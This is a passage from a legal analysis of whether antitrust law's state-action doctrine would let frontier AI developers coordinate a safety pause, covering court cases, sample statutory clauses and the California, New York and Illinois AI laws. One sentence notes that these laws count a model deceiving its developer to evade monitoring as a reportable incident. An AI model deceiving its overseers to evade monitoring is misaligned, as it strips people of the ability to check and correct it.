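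Miller, a private practitioner, similarly argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing avenues leave more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. Hanley and Rao (2026) are harsher. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, they call the companies' request a "ruse" and propose a way to structure safety talks without an exemption.

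This view is persuasive for much of what developers want to do. Felstead also considers cross-testing and the exchange of incident reports fairly safe, and a favorable letter might be enough to reassure a nervous general counsel. The companies would learn from it which subjects not to discuss, such as prices and release dates.

The argument is much weaker for a coordinated pause. One of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's respondents observed that, under *Professional Engineers*, agencies might not be allowed to weigh safety benefits against harm to competition. An agency that accepted this reading could clear a pause only by finding that it helped competition or did not restrain it, a hard finding to make about an agreement to hold back products.

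General guidance has the same limits, and at present there is little of it. In December 2024, the agencies withdrew their main guidelines on cooperation among competitors, which dated from 2000. They said, among other reasons, that the guidelines risked creating safe harbors "that have no basis in federal antitrust statutes". In February 2026, under a new administration, they asked for public comment on possible new guidance. The technology policy think tank ITIF, in its *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission*, urges them to restore the old safe harbors and add to them.

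The old safe harbors would have given frontier developers little protection. The general one covered agreements under the rule of reason whose participants together held no more than 20 percent of the market. Another covered joint research if at least three independent rivals outside the project could do similar work. A pause needs almost every leading developer to join, so it would probably have failed both tests. A third safe harbor, which the Justice Department withdrew in 2023, protected exchanges of information through an outside manager if the data were more than three months old and came from at least five companies. The four defendants in *Buist* would have been too few to qualify, and a warning about a dangerous model would be of little use after three months.

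An agreement outside the safe harbors was not necessarily illegal, and new guidelines could include a safe harbor designed for urgent safety warnings. But that safe harbor would describe only when the agencies expected to sue, and a judge hearing a subscriber's lawsuit would not have to follow it.

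## How clearly must a state authorize rivals to agree?

Since no federal agency can immunize a pause on its own authority, developers who wanted protection without an act of Congress would have to go to a state legislature. The statute it passed would first have to meet the clear-articulation test. California's wine law met that test easily in *Midcal*, but most statutes are less explicit. The Supreme Court has worked out how clear a statute must be largely through suits against cities, but it applies the same test to private companies.

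### Silence is not permission

One early case concerned a pause on a cable company's expansion. In 1964 Boulder, Colorado, granted the company a nonexclusive permit for cable television. The company served only one neighborhood, where about a fifth of the city's residents lived and broadcast signals did not reach. By the late 1970s cable could carry many more channels, and in May 1979 the company told the city council that it planned to expand. A potential competitor wrote to the council in July. Council members feared that the existing company's head start would let it win the whole city, so they barred it from expanding for three months while they drafted new rules and invited other applicants.

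The company sued under section 1. Boulder claimed immunity under Colorado's home-rule amendment, which gives cities and towns of at least 2,000 people full self-government in local matters. The Supreme Court ruled against the city, five to three, in *Community Communications Co., Inc. v. City of Boulder, Colorado* (1982). The majority assumed that the amendment gave Boulder the power to impose the moratorium. But Colorado had no policy on cable television, and the Court held that a state's "mere neutrality" is not authorization. Under Boulder's theory, one city could choose a cable monopoly and another could choose open competition, and Colorado would have approved both in advance. Colorado filed a brief opposing the city.

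Justice Stevens added in a concurrence that Boulder had lost only its immunity. Whether the moratorium violated the Sherman Act was a separate question, which he thought harder than the dissenters assumed. AI developers would likewise lose only their immunity if their statute turned out to be too vague. They could still defend their agreement on the merits, though *Professional Engineers* weakens that defense.

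### Permission is enough

Immunity does not require a state to order companies to restrain competition. The Court settled this in *Southern Motor Carriers Rate Conference v. United States* (1985), which is a close precedent for a safety agreement that developers draft and a state approves.

Public service commissions in North Carolina, Georgia, Tennessee and Mississippi set the rates that truckers charged for carrying general goods within the state. The truckers proposed the rates, and all four states let them first agree on a joint proposal through private associations called rate bureaus. Nobody had to take part, and a member could file its own rate instead. In 1976 the federal government sued two of the bureaus for price fixing and won in the lower courts. The appeals court held that companies have immunity only for conduct that a state compels.

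The Supreme Court reversed by seven votes to two. It explained why a state might prefer to permit joint proposals without requiring them. Truckers could share the cost of preparing a proposal, and the commissions had fewer proposals to study. If the joint rate was too high, a trucker could file a lower one and take business from the others. The Court also worried that a compulsion rule would backfire by leading states to make restraints mandatory in order to protect them. A state could therefore let willing developers join a pause without requiring the rest to do so, although developers may not want to pause while others keep training.

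Three of the four states had statutes that expressly allowed joint proposals. Mississippi's legislature had never mentioned them and had told its commission only to prescribe "just and reasonable" rates. The Court found this sufficient. Because the legislature had required the commission to set trucking rates rather than leave them to the market, it could let the commission decide the details of rate-setting. The Court did not want to require express authority for each thing an agency does, because agencies exist partly to handle problems that legislators cannot foresee. That reasoning would help an AI statute, which has to cover models nobody has built yet.

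But the Court noted that the commissions could not have immunized the truckers on their own, because the policy had to come from the legislature. A state AI office that approved a pause under a general power to protect the public would have the same problem as Boulder.

Justice Stevens, dissenting with Justice White, thought that the four states merely tolerated price fixing. He reasoned that if truckers were free to skip the joint proposals, the proposals could not matter much to the states' programs, which would survive without an exemption. He would have granted immunity only where a program could not work without it, as with the raisin growers. A voluntary pause might well fail that stricter test. Stevens was in the minority in 1985, but support has since grown for his starting point that courts should be reluctant to infer exceptions to the Sherman Act.

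### From "foreseeable" to "inherent, logical, or ordinary"

On the day it ruled for the truckers, the Court also decided a case that four towns had brought against the neighboring city of Eau Claire, Wisconsin. Eau Claire owned the only sewage treatment plant available to the towns, and it refused to treat their sewage. It would serve landowners in the towns only if a majority in their area voted to join the city, and those landowners also had to use the city's sewage pipes. The towns wanted to run their own collection systems, and they accused Eau Claire of using its monopoly on sewage treatment to gain a monopoly on sewage collection.

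Wisconsin's statutes let a city choose which outlying areas to serve and relieved it of any duty to serve the rest. They did not mention competition. Justice Powell's opinion in *Town of Hallie v. City of Eau Claire* (1985) held that they did not need to, because harm to competition was a "foreseeable result" of a power to refuse service. Powell thought it unrealistic to expect a legislature to list every effect of a statute. Unlike Colorado, Wisconsin had addressed the subject in dispute and given its cities a specific power over it.

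Foreseeability can be read narrowly or broadly. The Court read it broadly in the *Omni* billboard case of 1991, where a general zoning law was enough, and some lower courts went further. The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia, eventually asked only whether a legislature could reasonably have anticipated the harm, and it approved a hospital monopoly under that standard.

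A 1941 Georgia law allows cities and counties to create public hospital authorities and gives them 27 powers, including the power to acquire hospitals. The authority in Albany, Georgia, owned Phoebe Putney Memorial Hospital and leased it to a private nonprofit company for $1 a year. Memorial had 75 percent of the local market for acute care sold to commercial health plans. Its only competitor in the county, two miles away, had 11 percent. In 2010 the nonprofit's parent company negotiated to buy the competitor and brought the authority a plan. The authority would buy the hospital with money the parent controlled, then lease it to the parent's subsidiary, also for $1 a year. The authority approved the plan unanimously.

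The Federal Trade Commission sued over the deal. The Eleventh Circuit agreed that, on the facts alleged, the deal would substantially reduce competition or even create a monopoly. But it held the deal immune, reasoning that a legislature that lets public bodies buy hospitals must expect some of them to buy rival hospitals.

The Supreme Court unanimously reversed in *Federal Trade Commission v. Phoebe Putney Health System, Inc.* (2013). Justice Sotomayor's opinion held that the lower court had applied foreseeability "too loosely". Displacing competition must be the "inherent, logical, or ordinary result" of using the power that the state granted, not just a harm that a legislator could have predicted. Zoning regularly has that result, but buying a hospital usually does not. An authority's first purchase replaces a private owner with a public one, and a later purchase threatens competition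 only in a market big enough for two hospitals and small enough for their merger to matter. Georgia had given its authorities much the same power to buy property that any corporation has, and that power does not imply permission to monopolize.

AI developers might be tempted to copy another of the hospitals' arguments, that Georgia already limited competition in health care by requiring a state certificate to open or greatly expand a hospital. Sotomayor answered that a limit on new hospitals does not imply a policy in favor of merging existing ones. She cited *Cantor v. Detroit Edison* (1976), in which Michigan's regulation of electricity rates did not protect a utility that took sales from other sellers by giving away light bulbs.

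They also argued that courts should resolve doubts in favor of immunity, out of respect for the states. The Court replied that immunity is disfavored. Twenty states had themselves sided with the FTC, fearing that under the looser rule a legislature would have to add a disclaimer whenever it gave a local body ordinary business powers, or risk authorizing a monopoly by accident.

### How courts have applied the test since 2013

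The Court did not overrule *Hallie* or *Omni* in *Phoebe Putney*, and defendants have used this to play down the decision, according to IR Global's *Clear Articulation and the Classic Antitrust Case of FTC v. Phoebe Putney*. The Eleventh Circuit was not persuaded in *Diverse Power v. City of LaGrange* (2019), where it held that a Georgia law giving a city a monopoly over water did not authorize the city to make water customers take another of its utility services. A headline in the law firm Bona Law's *Antitrust News* (2019) described the ruling as agreement that *Phoebe Putney* "really did change" the test.

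Two recent appeals show how clearly a state must authorize a loss of competition. In one, *Cherry Grove Beach Gear, LLC v. City of North Myrtle Beach* (2025), the Fourth Circuit ruled for the city in an opinion by Judge Gregory. A small company in South Carolina rented out beach chairs and umbrellas and set them up on the sand. In 2022, after the company's competitors complained, the city passed an ordinance allowing only city officials to set up rented equipment on its beaches. State law lets a city hire a private company to provide lifeguards and give that company the exclusive right to rent out beach equipment. The plaintiff admitted that the city could have created a private monopoly but argued that it could not keep the monopoly for itself. The court rejected that argument because South Carolina had plainly contemplated the loss of competition when it let the city establish an exclusive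 franchise. The state did not have to anticipate every form that the loss might take.

In *Megatel Homes, L.L.C. v. City of Mansfield, Texas* (May 2026), the Fifth Circuit ruled against the city in an opinion by Judge Higginson. A developer wanted to build on 517 acres outside Mansfield. A state certificate gave a local water utility the exclusive right, and the duty, to supply the land. But the utility had promised the city by contract not to sell water there without the city's consent. The complaint alleges that the city said "If you control the tap you kinda control the world," and that it demanded annexation and various fees, then refused to sign a deal even after the developer accepted its terms.

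The Fifth Circuit asks whether state law authorizes the defendant to do what it did, and whether the state meant to displace competition by allowing it. Both sides agreed that Texas had displaced competition in retail water, and the state's water code describes retail utilities as monopolies "by definition". But Texas had given the monopoly to the utility, and nothing in the code gave Mansfield a veto. The court therefore reversed the dismissal of the developer's antitrust claims and left the lower court to decide whether they were sound.

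Both cities had exercised a power that the statute seemed to assign to someone else. North Myrtle Beach won because South Carolina had let the city decide whether there would be a monopoly. Mansfield had acquired its control by private contract, as AI developers would acquire control over one another's releases. A court would probably ask who may restrain competition under the statute, as well as how.

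### Three clauses for an AI statute

Suppose a state created an Office of AI Safety and its legislature was considering three clauses, all invented here. The first is a safety mandate:

> A frontier developer shall take reasonable care to prevent its models from causing catastrophic harm. The Office may issue rules to carry out this section.

This clause would not cover any agreement between rivals, because a general power to regulate an industry does not authorize the companies in it to restrain competition. Developers could argue that an agreement to pause was foreseeable, because a company that is careful alone falls behind. The Georgia hospitals similarly argued that buying a competitor was the sensible way for a public authority short of beds to serve its community. The Court replied that a goal of better care does not suggest that the state wanted authorities to reach it by creating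 monopolies.

The Office also could not protect the developers from antitrust liability by issuing a rule that permitted pauses. Mississippi's commission could fill in the details because the legislature had already removed trucking rates from the market. Under a duty of care, developers still compete over how fast they improve their models, subject to a minimum standard of safety.

The second clause is a duty to share incident reports:

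> A frontier developer that discovers a critical safety incident shall report its technical causes to the Office and to every other frontier developer within 72 hours.

Developers who sent these reports would be obeying an order, so they might not need immunity. If they did need it, the clause would cover the exchange of technical facts, even if a report let rivals infer something about an unreleased model. It would probably also cover an agreement on a common format or a secure channel, since competitors ordinarily need such an agreement to exchange information.

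The information-sharing clause would not cover what the companies agreed to do after reading the reports. If three of them learned of a dangerous capability and jointly postponed their next models, they would be restraining output, while the statute authorizes only sharing information. The clause would also not cover developers who added release dates or prices to their incident reports. The state must have authorized the particular restraint, as the city of LaGrange found when it tried to extend its water monopoly to another service. The Ninth Circuit was similarly strict in 2018 about a Seattle ordinance that let ride-hail drivers bargain together over pay.

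The third clause is an express power to agree on pauses:

> Frontier developers may agree with one another to suspend the training or release of any model that fails a safety test adopted by the Office, if the Office has reviewed and approved the agreement. The legislature intends such agreements to displace competition in the development and release of those models.

This clause should satisfy the clear-articulation test for the main restraint in a coordinated pause, because it identifies the companies, the conduct and the models, and the harm to competition is inherent in what it permits. The legislature would not have to specify the notice period, the inspections or the penalties for cheating. The National Association of Attorneys General describes two 2019 rulings by federal trial courts in Alaska and California on contracts between teachers' unions and school districts. Both courts found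 that the state had clearly authorized collective bargaining, although its statutes did not set out the individual terms of the contracts.

Terms that restrain something else would still be exposed to antitrust claims. The third clause does not cover a cap on computing power for models that have passed the test, a minimum price for existing models or a promise not to hire one another's researchers. After *Megatel*, it would also be risky to assume that the clause covers participants other than frontier developers, such as a cloud company that agrees to withhold computing power from a developer outside the pact. Even a pause run through separate contracts with a shared auditor might fall outside the words "agree with one another", so a legislature that wants to protect that design should name it in the statute.

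Companies might prefer a shorter and broader clause: "Agreements among frontier developers to reduce AI risk are lawful and exempt from the antitrust laws." The intent would be clear, but *Parker* ruled out immunity by bare declaration, and *Southern Motor Carriers* left that rule in place. The states in *Southern Motor Carriers* had replaced market rates for trucking with rates that a public commission could accept, reject or change. The short clause would replace competition with only the companies' own judgment. It would also leave unclear what the state had authorized, since developers could describe almost any agreement as a way to reduce risk.

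## Do the AI laws that states have passed qualify?

No state has passed a law that would protect a coordinated pause. Laws in California, New York and Illinois regulate each frontier developer separately. Developers must publish safety plans, report incidents and, in Illinois, hire auditors. None of the laws mentions agreements between developers or gives an official the power to approve or change one.

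The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. New York enacted its RAISE Act in 2025 but replaced it before it took effect. The replacement became law on March 27, 2026, according to PolicyRisk's bill tracker, *New York S 8828* (2026). It brought the act closer to SB 53 and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, making Illinois the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on January 1, 2027, but Illinois gives developers another year before they must publish frameworks or undergo audits.

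### What the three laws require

The laws share most of their definitions. A frontier model is one that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, and a "large" frontier developer is one with annual revenue above $500 million, counting its affiliates. The main duty is that each large developer must write, publish and follow its own "frontier AI framework", which describes how it tests for and reduces catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident.

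The table compares SB 53 with New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Frontier developers, with heavier duties for large ones | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | The same as California |
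| Main duties | Publish a framework, and a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 15 days; summarize the risks of internal use every three months | The same, but report incidents within 72 hours; large developers also file a disclosure statement | The same as New York, plus a yearly independent audit of large developers from 2028 |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the attorney general |
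| What the agency may order | Nothing about a model; it may accept compliance with equivalent federal reporting rules | More reporting or publication; fines of $1,000 a day for a missing disclosure statement | Fines of $1,000 a day for a missing disclosure statement |
| Penalties the attorney general may seek | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
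| Clause letting developers agree with one another | None | None | None |

In New York and Illinois, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. This requirement comes closer than any other provision in the three laws to a power to hold back a model. But the statement mainly covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contact people. Neither law mentions refusing a statement because a model is dangerous.

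### A search of the three texts

The word "antitrust" does not appear in SB 53, in the operative sections of the RAISE Act or in the AI sections of the Illinois act.

The word "competition" appears once in these laws, in the California Legislature's finding that "greater transparency can also advance accountability, competition, and public trust". This hurts the developers' case, because a company claiming that California meant to displace competition would have to explain why the legislature listed it among the law's benefits.

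The word "coordinate" is almost as rare. New York's office may consider "the need for coordinating" with other agencies or entities when it decides whether to pass an incident report to another part of government. In California, "coordination" appears only in the official summary printed before the act, in a passage about state agencies taking an inventory of their own software.

The word "standards" appears often in all three laws. Most importantly, a framework must describe how the developer incorporates "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The word also refers to federal reporting standards that a state may accept in place of its own, and to the auditing standards that Illinois auditors must follow.

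New York and Illinois define a "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert", and a frontier developer is a kind of person. The definition probably ensures only that a consortium that trains a frontier model has the same duties as a company would. It doesn't give competitors permission to form a consortium, so several labs probably couldn't use it to call themselves one developer and publish one framework with a joint pause in it.

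### Which conduct could qualify

Companies need no immunity for most of what these laws require, because a company that obeys the state has not agreed to anything with a rival, just as the landlords in *Fisher* had not. The table applies both tests to what the three laws require of developers and to what developers might want to do together.

| Conduct | Does it involve an agreement among rivals? | Clear articulation | Active supervision | Position under section 1 |
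|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filing incident reports with the state | No | Yes, the state requires it | Officials must review the reports | No immunity needed |
| Publishing a framework | No | Yes, the state requires it | Little; the attorney general can sue over a missing or broken framework | No immunity needed |
| Undergoing an Illinois audit | No | Yes, the state requires it | Little; the state receives a redacted report | No immunity needed |
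| Warning rivals directly about an incident | Possibly | No | No | No immunity, but low risk if limited to technical facts |
| Agreeing on common safety tests | Yes | Doubtful | No | No immunity; probably the rule of reason |
| Agreeing to pause | Yes | No | No | No immunity; possible per se liability |

Each audit contract is between one developer and its auditor. The Illinois General Assembly barred either from having a financial interest in the other and barred payments that depend on the audit's result. Several developers could separately hire the same firm without breaking these rules. If they also agreed that a bad audit at one company would stop work at the others, they would create the mutual-auditor version of a pause, which Illinois has not authorized.

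The laws do little to help developers share safety information with each other. Developers report incidents to the state, which keeps the reports confidential and may share them only with other parts of government. Other developers will see the same anonymized annual summary as the public, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. A developer that calls its competitors with an urgent warning is therefore acting on its own initiative. Felstead's analysis suggests that the call would carry little antitrust risk, but the developer could not claim to be carrying out state policy.

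The reporting duties also fit poorly with Alaga and Schuett's design, in which a failed test for dangerous capabilities triggers a coordinated pause. Under these laws, a "critical safety incident" usually means that a catastrophic risk has caused harm, or that the theft or loss of control of a model has led to death or injury. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. If a developer's tests showed that its unreleased model could help someone build a biological weapon, that result alone would not require an incident report. A large developer would have to summarize its assessment when it released the model, or in a quarterly summary if the risk came from using the model internally.

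### The best case for an existing law

A lawyer defending a pause under these statutes would probably start with the frameworks. Companies cannot easily reach an industry consensus on best practices without talking to one another, so the lawyer could argue that the legislatures must have expected some joint work. A framework must also cover the thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous, the precautions that follow and the review before release, and holding back a model that crosses a threshold is an obvious precaution.

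Suppose the leading developers chose a common threshold and agreed to stop training any model that crossed it. They could call this an industry-consensus best practice and copy it into their frameworks. Each large developer would then be legally required to follow it, because all three states punish large developers that break their own frameworks. From 2028, an auditor in Illinois would check compliance every year.

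The lawyer could cite *Southern Motor Carriers*, in which Mississippi's truckers had immunity for joint proposals that the state's legislature had never mentioned. They could also point out that the California and New York legislatures expressed concern for "collective safety".

This is a respectable argument for letting developers discuss testing methods, but it doesn't work for a pause. Mississippi had taken trucking rates out of the market, and none of the three states has done the same with the release of AI models. The California Legislature found that the major developers had already adopted frameworks voluntarily and that the problem was uneven reporting. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of AI laws through June 2026, found more broadly that the strictest state bills failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice passed. Laws that make companies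 write down what they already do leave competition between them mostly unchanged.

The reference to consensus also offers only limited support for immunity. A large developer must describe how it approaches incorporating best practices, but it could probably explain in its framework that it follows only some of them. A consensus can form through published research or a standards body without anyone promising to withhold a product. An agreed limit on output is hardly the "ordinary result" of asking companies to describe their safety practices, which *Phoebe Putney* would require it to be.

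The phrase "collective safety" has a similar problem. The California and New York legislatures used it in a sentence that declared their intent "to create more transparency" and said that safety would depend partly on developers "taking due care", which is a hope about how each company will behave. A California Assembly committee analysis described SB 53 as taking "a very light-touch approach", much narrower than the bill the governor had vetoed the year before.

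Each law also contains a clause preserving other legal duties. The duties it creates "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law", and those remedies include a subscriber's claim for triple damages under the Sherman Act. Legislatures often use such language without thinking about antitrust, so a court might not treat the clause as decisive. But it would make it harder for developers to argue that the legislature had implicitly displaced competition.

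Even if a court found clear authorization, the developers would fail the supervision test, for much the same reason as the wine-pricing scheme in *Midcal*. Under SB 53, developers write their own frameworks, as the wine producers wrote their own price schedules, and the state only punishes developers for departing from them. No official has to assess whether a threshold is sensible or whether a pause has lasted too long.

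The Illinois audit would not fill this gap. The auditor is a private firm that the developer chooses and pays. It reports on the developer's internal controls and on whether the developer has substantially complied with the act. It has no duty to assess how a pause would harm customers and no power to change the pause's terms.

A more modest argument, based on New York's law, has a better chance. The New York State Legislature let the state's new office consider further reporting or publication requirements, including for "sharing plans and protocols". The phrase is ambiguous, but the office might use it to make each developer publish a plan for warning others about incidents. Developers could then cite a state rule to defend exchanging technical facts, but they would still have no protection for an agreement to pause afterward.

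### Committing to stop without an agreement

These laws may be more useful for a pause that involves no agreement. A large developer could commit on its own, in its framework, to stop training any model that fails a certain test. If it kept training a model that failed, the attorney general could sue. Competitors would therefore have more reason to believe this commitment than one made in a press release, which could ease the lack of trust that defeated the 2023 call for a six-month pause.

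The commitment would not be very strong, however. A developer can rewrite its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so its rivals might learn of the change a month late. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue for any company that counts as a large developer, so a company that thought it was about to win the race might well break its commitment and pay the penalty.

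Developers would also have to be careful about how they arrived at similar frameworks. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a theater manager in Texas sent eight film distributors the same letter, naming all eight as recipients, and asked each to impose minimum ticket prices and other terms on competing theaters. The distributors mostly complied, and the Supreme Court held that this was enough to find a conspiracy without proof that they had spoken to one another. A framework in which a company promised to stop as soon as four named rivals adopted the same rule would be risky because it resembles that letter. A rule that the company would follow regardless of its rivals is safer, but developers have been reluctant to make that kind of promise.

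### Pending bills and testing programs

Massachusetts may soon add a stricter law. In July 2026, its Senate passed an economic development bill that would require developers to hire independent evaluators to assess their models for catastrophic risks every four months. Anthropic supports the AI provisions, while OpenAI and Google oppose them, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. An earlier text, the Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224*, also called for published risk reports, updated at least every 180 days.

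The House version has no such provisions, and negotiators from the two chambers have been working on a compromise since July 30. The bill will die if the chambers do not agree by the end of the session on January 5, 2027 (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*).

The Illinois audit checks whether a company follows its own rules. The Massachusetts plan would go further by having an evaluator test the model itself, giving developers regular, independent results that could prompt a coordinated pause. But the plan would place this duty on each company separately. If three companies received alarming results in the same month and agreed to stop together, theirs would still be a private agreement that the state had not authorized.

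California is considering a similar bill, the Assure Act, which would put outside auditors in the major AI companies and extend the state's rules to more companies and to model development (Washenko 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*). Like the Illinois audit, a requirement to admit an auditor needs no immunity, and it authorizes nothing beyond the audit.

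Other proposals rely on independent verification organizations, private bodies that a state would license to check developers against safety standards. California's SB 813 is the best-known example. Under its 2025 version, the attorney general would have designated private organizations to certify AI developers, and certified developers would have had a defense in some lawsuits over harm caused by their models. The bill does not appear to have become law before the legislature's two-year session ended in November 2026. Interest in California had turned to mandatory audits by October, according to News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

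SB 813's defense concerned injury claims, not Sherman Act claims. A legislature that expressly grants one legal protection and does not mention another has probably not granted the second. A verification scheme could still lead to joint restraints if all the leading developers chose the same organization and it told them to hold back any model that failed its test. A court would then ask whether the legislature had authorized that limit on output or only the certification of safe practices. It would also ask who controlled the organization, since a body run by the developers could not credibly supervise them.

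Utah and Texas have programs, often called sandboxes, that ease regulation for companies testing AI. Since 2024, Utah has let companies sign agreements with the state that reduce their exposure to certain state rules while they test an AI product. Since 2026, Texas has let approved companies test AI systems for up to three years without some of the state licenses they would otherwise need. Both programs might look like precedents, because an official reviews a company's plan and grants it legal protection.

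But the protection covers only state rules, and each company deals with the state about its own product. Neither program authorizes participants to make agreements with one another, and a state official cannot waive the Sherman Act by signing a contract with a company. The two states also created these programs to help companies bring AI products to market sooner, so developers could hardly cite them as evidence of a state policy to hold models back.

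## How closely must a state supervise the agreement?

If a legislature went further than California, New York and Illinois and enacted the third sample clause, frontier developers could agree to suspend models that fail a safety test once an Office of AI Safety had reviewed and approved the agreement. The clause would give developers clear permission, but they would still need active supervision by the state. Under *Midcal*, a state does not actively supervise an agreement if it merely enforces what private companies decide. Later cases show how much more officials have to do.

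### Power over the decision itself

Astoria, Oregon, a city of about 10,000 people, had one hospital in the 1970s, and most of the doctors on its staff were employees or partners of the Astoria Clinic. Timothy Patrick, a surgeon, turned down a partnership and opened a competing practice. Clinic doctors then sent surgical patients as far as 50 miles away instead of to him. Later, at a clinic surgeon's request, the hospital began a peer review, in which doctors judge a colleague's care. Another clinic partner chaired the committee that heard the charges, and Patrick resigned before it could rule. He sued under the Sherman Act, and a jury awarded him $650,000, which the judge tripled.

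The Ninth Circuit found substantial evidence of bad faith but threw out the award, reasoning that Oregon actively supervised peer review. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed in *Patrick v. Burget* (1988). Justice Marshall wrote that state officials must "have and exercise power to review particular anticompetitive acts of private ..." and must disapprove those that conflict with state policy. None of Oregon's supposed supervisors had that power. The health division could revoke the license of a hospital that had no peer-review procedure, but it could not overturn a result. Hospitals had to notify the medical licensing board when they ended a doctor's privileges, but the board could not restore them. If the state's courts heard such cases at all, they would check only that the procedure was reasonable and that some evidence supported the outcome.

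An AI office could easily end up in the health division's position. It might inspect every frontier developer, read their incident reports and receive notice of each pause, yet have no say over the pause. The office would then be supervising each company's safety, but immunity requires it to supervise the companies' agreement to hold models back, because that agreement restrains competition. An official would need the power to reject the agreement or change its terms.

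The Astoria doctors also argued that peer review protects patients and that the threat of antitrust suits would discourage doctors from taking part. Marshall replied that this was a complaint about applying antitrust law to medicine, which they should take to Congress. Developers who argue that a pause is too important to expose to lawsuits would probably get a similar answer.

### Silence does not count as approval

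Title insurance protects a property buyer against flaws in the seller's ownership. In 1985 the FTC accused six of the country's largest title insurers of fixing their fees for searching property records. In Connecticut, Wisconsin, Arizona and Montana, the insurers set joint fees through private rating bureaus licensed by the state. The bureaus filed these fees with the state insurance office, and the fees took effect unless the office objected within a set period, such as 30 days.

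These officials had the power that Oregon's lacked, but they rarely used it. Wisconsin approved a 1971 filing but did not receive the justification it had requested until 1978. Montana let a 1983 filing take effect immediately on the understanding that the bureau would send more profit data, but there was no evidence that it did. A Connecticut official testified that he had reviewed a 20 percent increase carefully but lacked the authority to question expenses he considered quite high.

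A federal appeals court held that the insurers were immune because each state had a staffed and funded program, gave officials enough legal power and showed "some basic level of activity". The Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to three in *FTC v. Ticor Title Ins. Co.* (1992), calling these factors only a starting point. Justice Kennedy wrote for the majority that "mere potential for state supervision" cannot replace an actual decision by the state. He explained that courts ask "whether the anticompetitive scheme is the State's own", not how well the state regulates. Wisconsin, Montana and 34 other states had argued against broad immunity.

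The Court ruled only on Wisconsin and Montana and sent the cases of the other two states back to the appeals court, which then sided with the FTC. The Court did not rule out lighter methods, such as checking a sample of the data or setting a rate of return in advance, nor did it rule out a program with an "infrequent lapse" of supervision.

Justice O'Connor's dissent describes a problem that AI developers would share. A regulated company does not control its regulator and may not know how carefully officials read its filings. It could therefore do the same thing in two states with identical laws and owe triple damages in only one. Justice Scalia agreed that some companies would refuse to take that chance and that some state programs would collapse as a result. He still voted with the majority because he saw no alternative under the existing test and doubted that private collusion deserved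 immunity at all.

The Court listed the constant requirements of active supervision in *North Carolina Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), a case about dentists on a licensing board who had forced cheaper competitors out of teeth whitening:

- The supervisor must review the substance of the decision, and not only the procedure behind it.
- The supervisor must have the power to veto or modify the decision.
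- The supervisor must actually make a decision.
- The supervisor must not be an active market participant.

The Court called the inquiry beyond this minimum "flexible and context-dependent". Officials do not have to take part in daily operations or manage every detail. But a program that meets all four requirements can still fail, because whether supervision is adequate also depends on the circumstances of each case.

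### What counts as evidence of review

Kentucky let household movers agree on joint rates, provided that the rates were "just and reasonable". An association of about 93 movers filed the rates with the state's Transportation Cabinet, where one employee reviewed them. State law called for the agency to determine the movers' costs and revenues, but the agency had stopped requiring financial reports. The employee relied on conversations with movers, publications such as the *Wall Street Journal* and his own experience. The association's notes on one rate increase included an instruction to take the filing to him "for acceptance stamp". In December 1999 the association asked for a further 10 percent increase because rates for moves between states had risen 5 percent, and he let it take effect.

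In *In the Matter of Kentucky Household Goods Carriers Association, Inc.* (2005), Deborah Majoras wrote for a unanimous FTC that Kentucky had not actively supervised the carriers' joint rates. The state agency had held no hearing on the rates since about 1960 and issued no written decisions. Majoras wrote that the FTC looks for a factual record, with notice and a chance for others to be heard; a written decision on the merits; and a specific assessment of how the private conduct meets the legislature's standards. No single item is essential, but Kentucky had none of them.

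The Sixth Circuit adopted the FTC's reasoning in *Kentucky Household Goods Carriers Association, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2006) and added that the state had shown little interest in defending its program. The Transportation Cabinet had largely stayed out of the trial, and Kentucky's attorney general had filed a brief supporting the FTC. A new governor or attorney general who disliked a state's AI pause could hurt the developers' defense in the same way.

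States can pass this test with ordinary regulatory work. Majoras cited a 1989 decision in which the FTC accepted Connecticut's supervision of truckers' joint rates. Truckers who wanted an increase of more than 5 percent had to submit their revenues and expenses. Officials compared the figures with a set ratio, held several public hearings and explained their decisions in writing.

After the dental-board ruling, the FTC's staff issued guidance in October 2015 on supervising licensing boards. According to JD Supra's *FTC Provides Guidance on State Regulatory Board Antitrust Liability*, the agency is more likely to find active supervision if the supervisor gathered the necessary information, evaluated the merits and issued a written decision with reasons. A board that does not follow the guidance may still have immunity, according to Epstein Becker Green's *FTC Issues State Action Guidance for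 State Regulatory Boards*. The guidance addresses boards, but private companies must pass the same supervision test.

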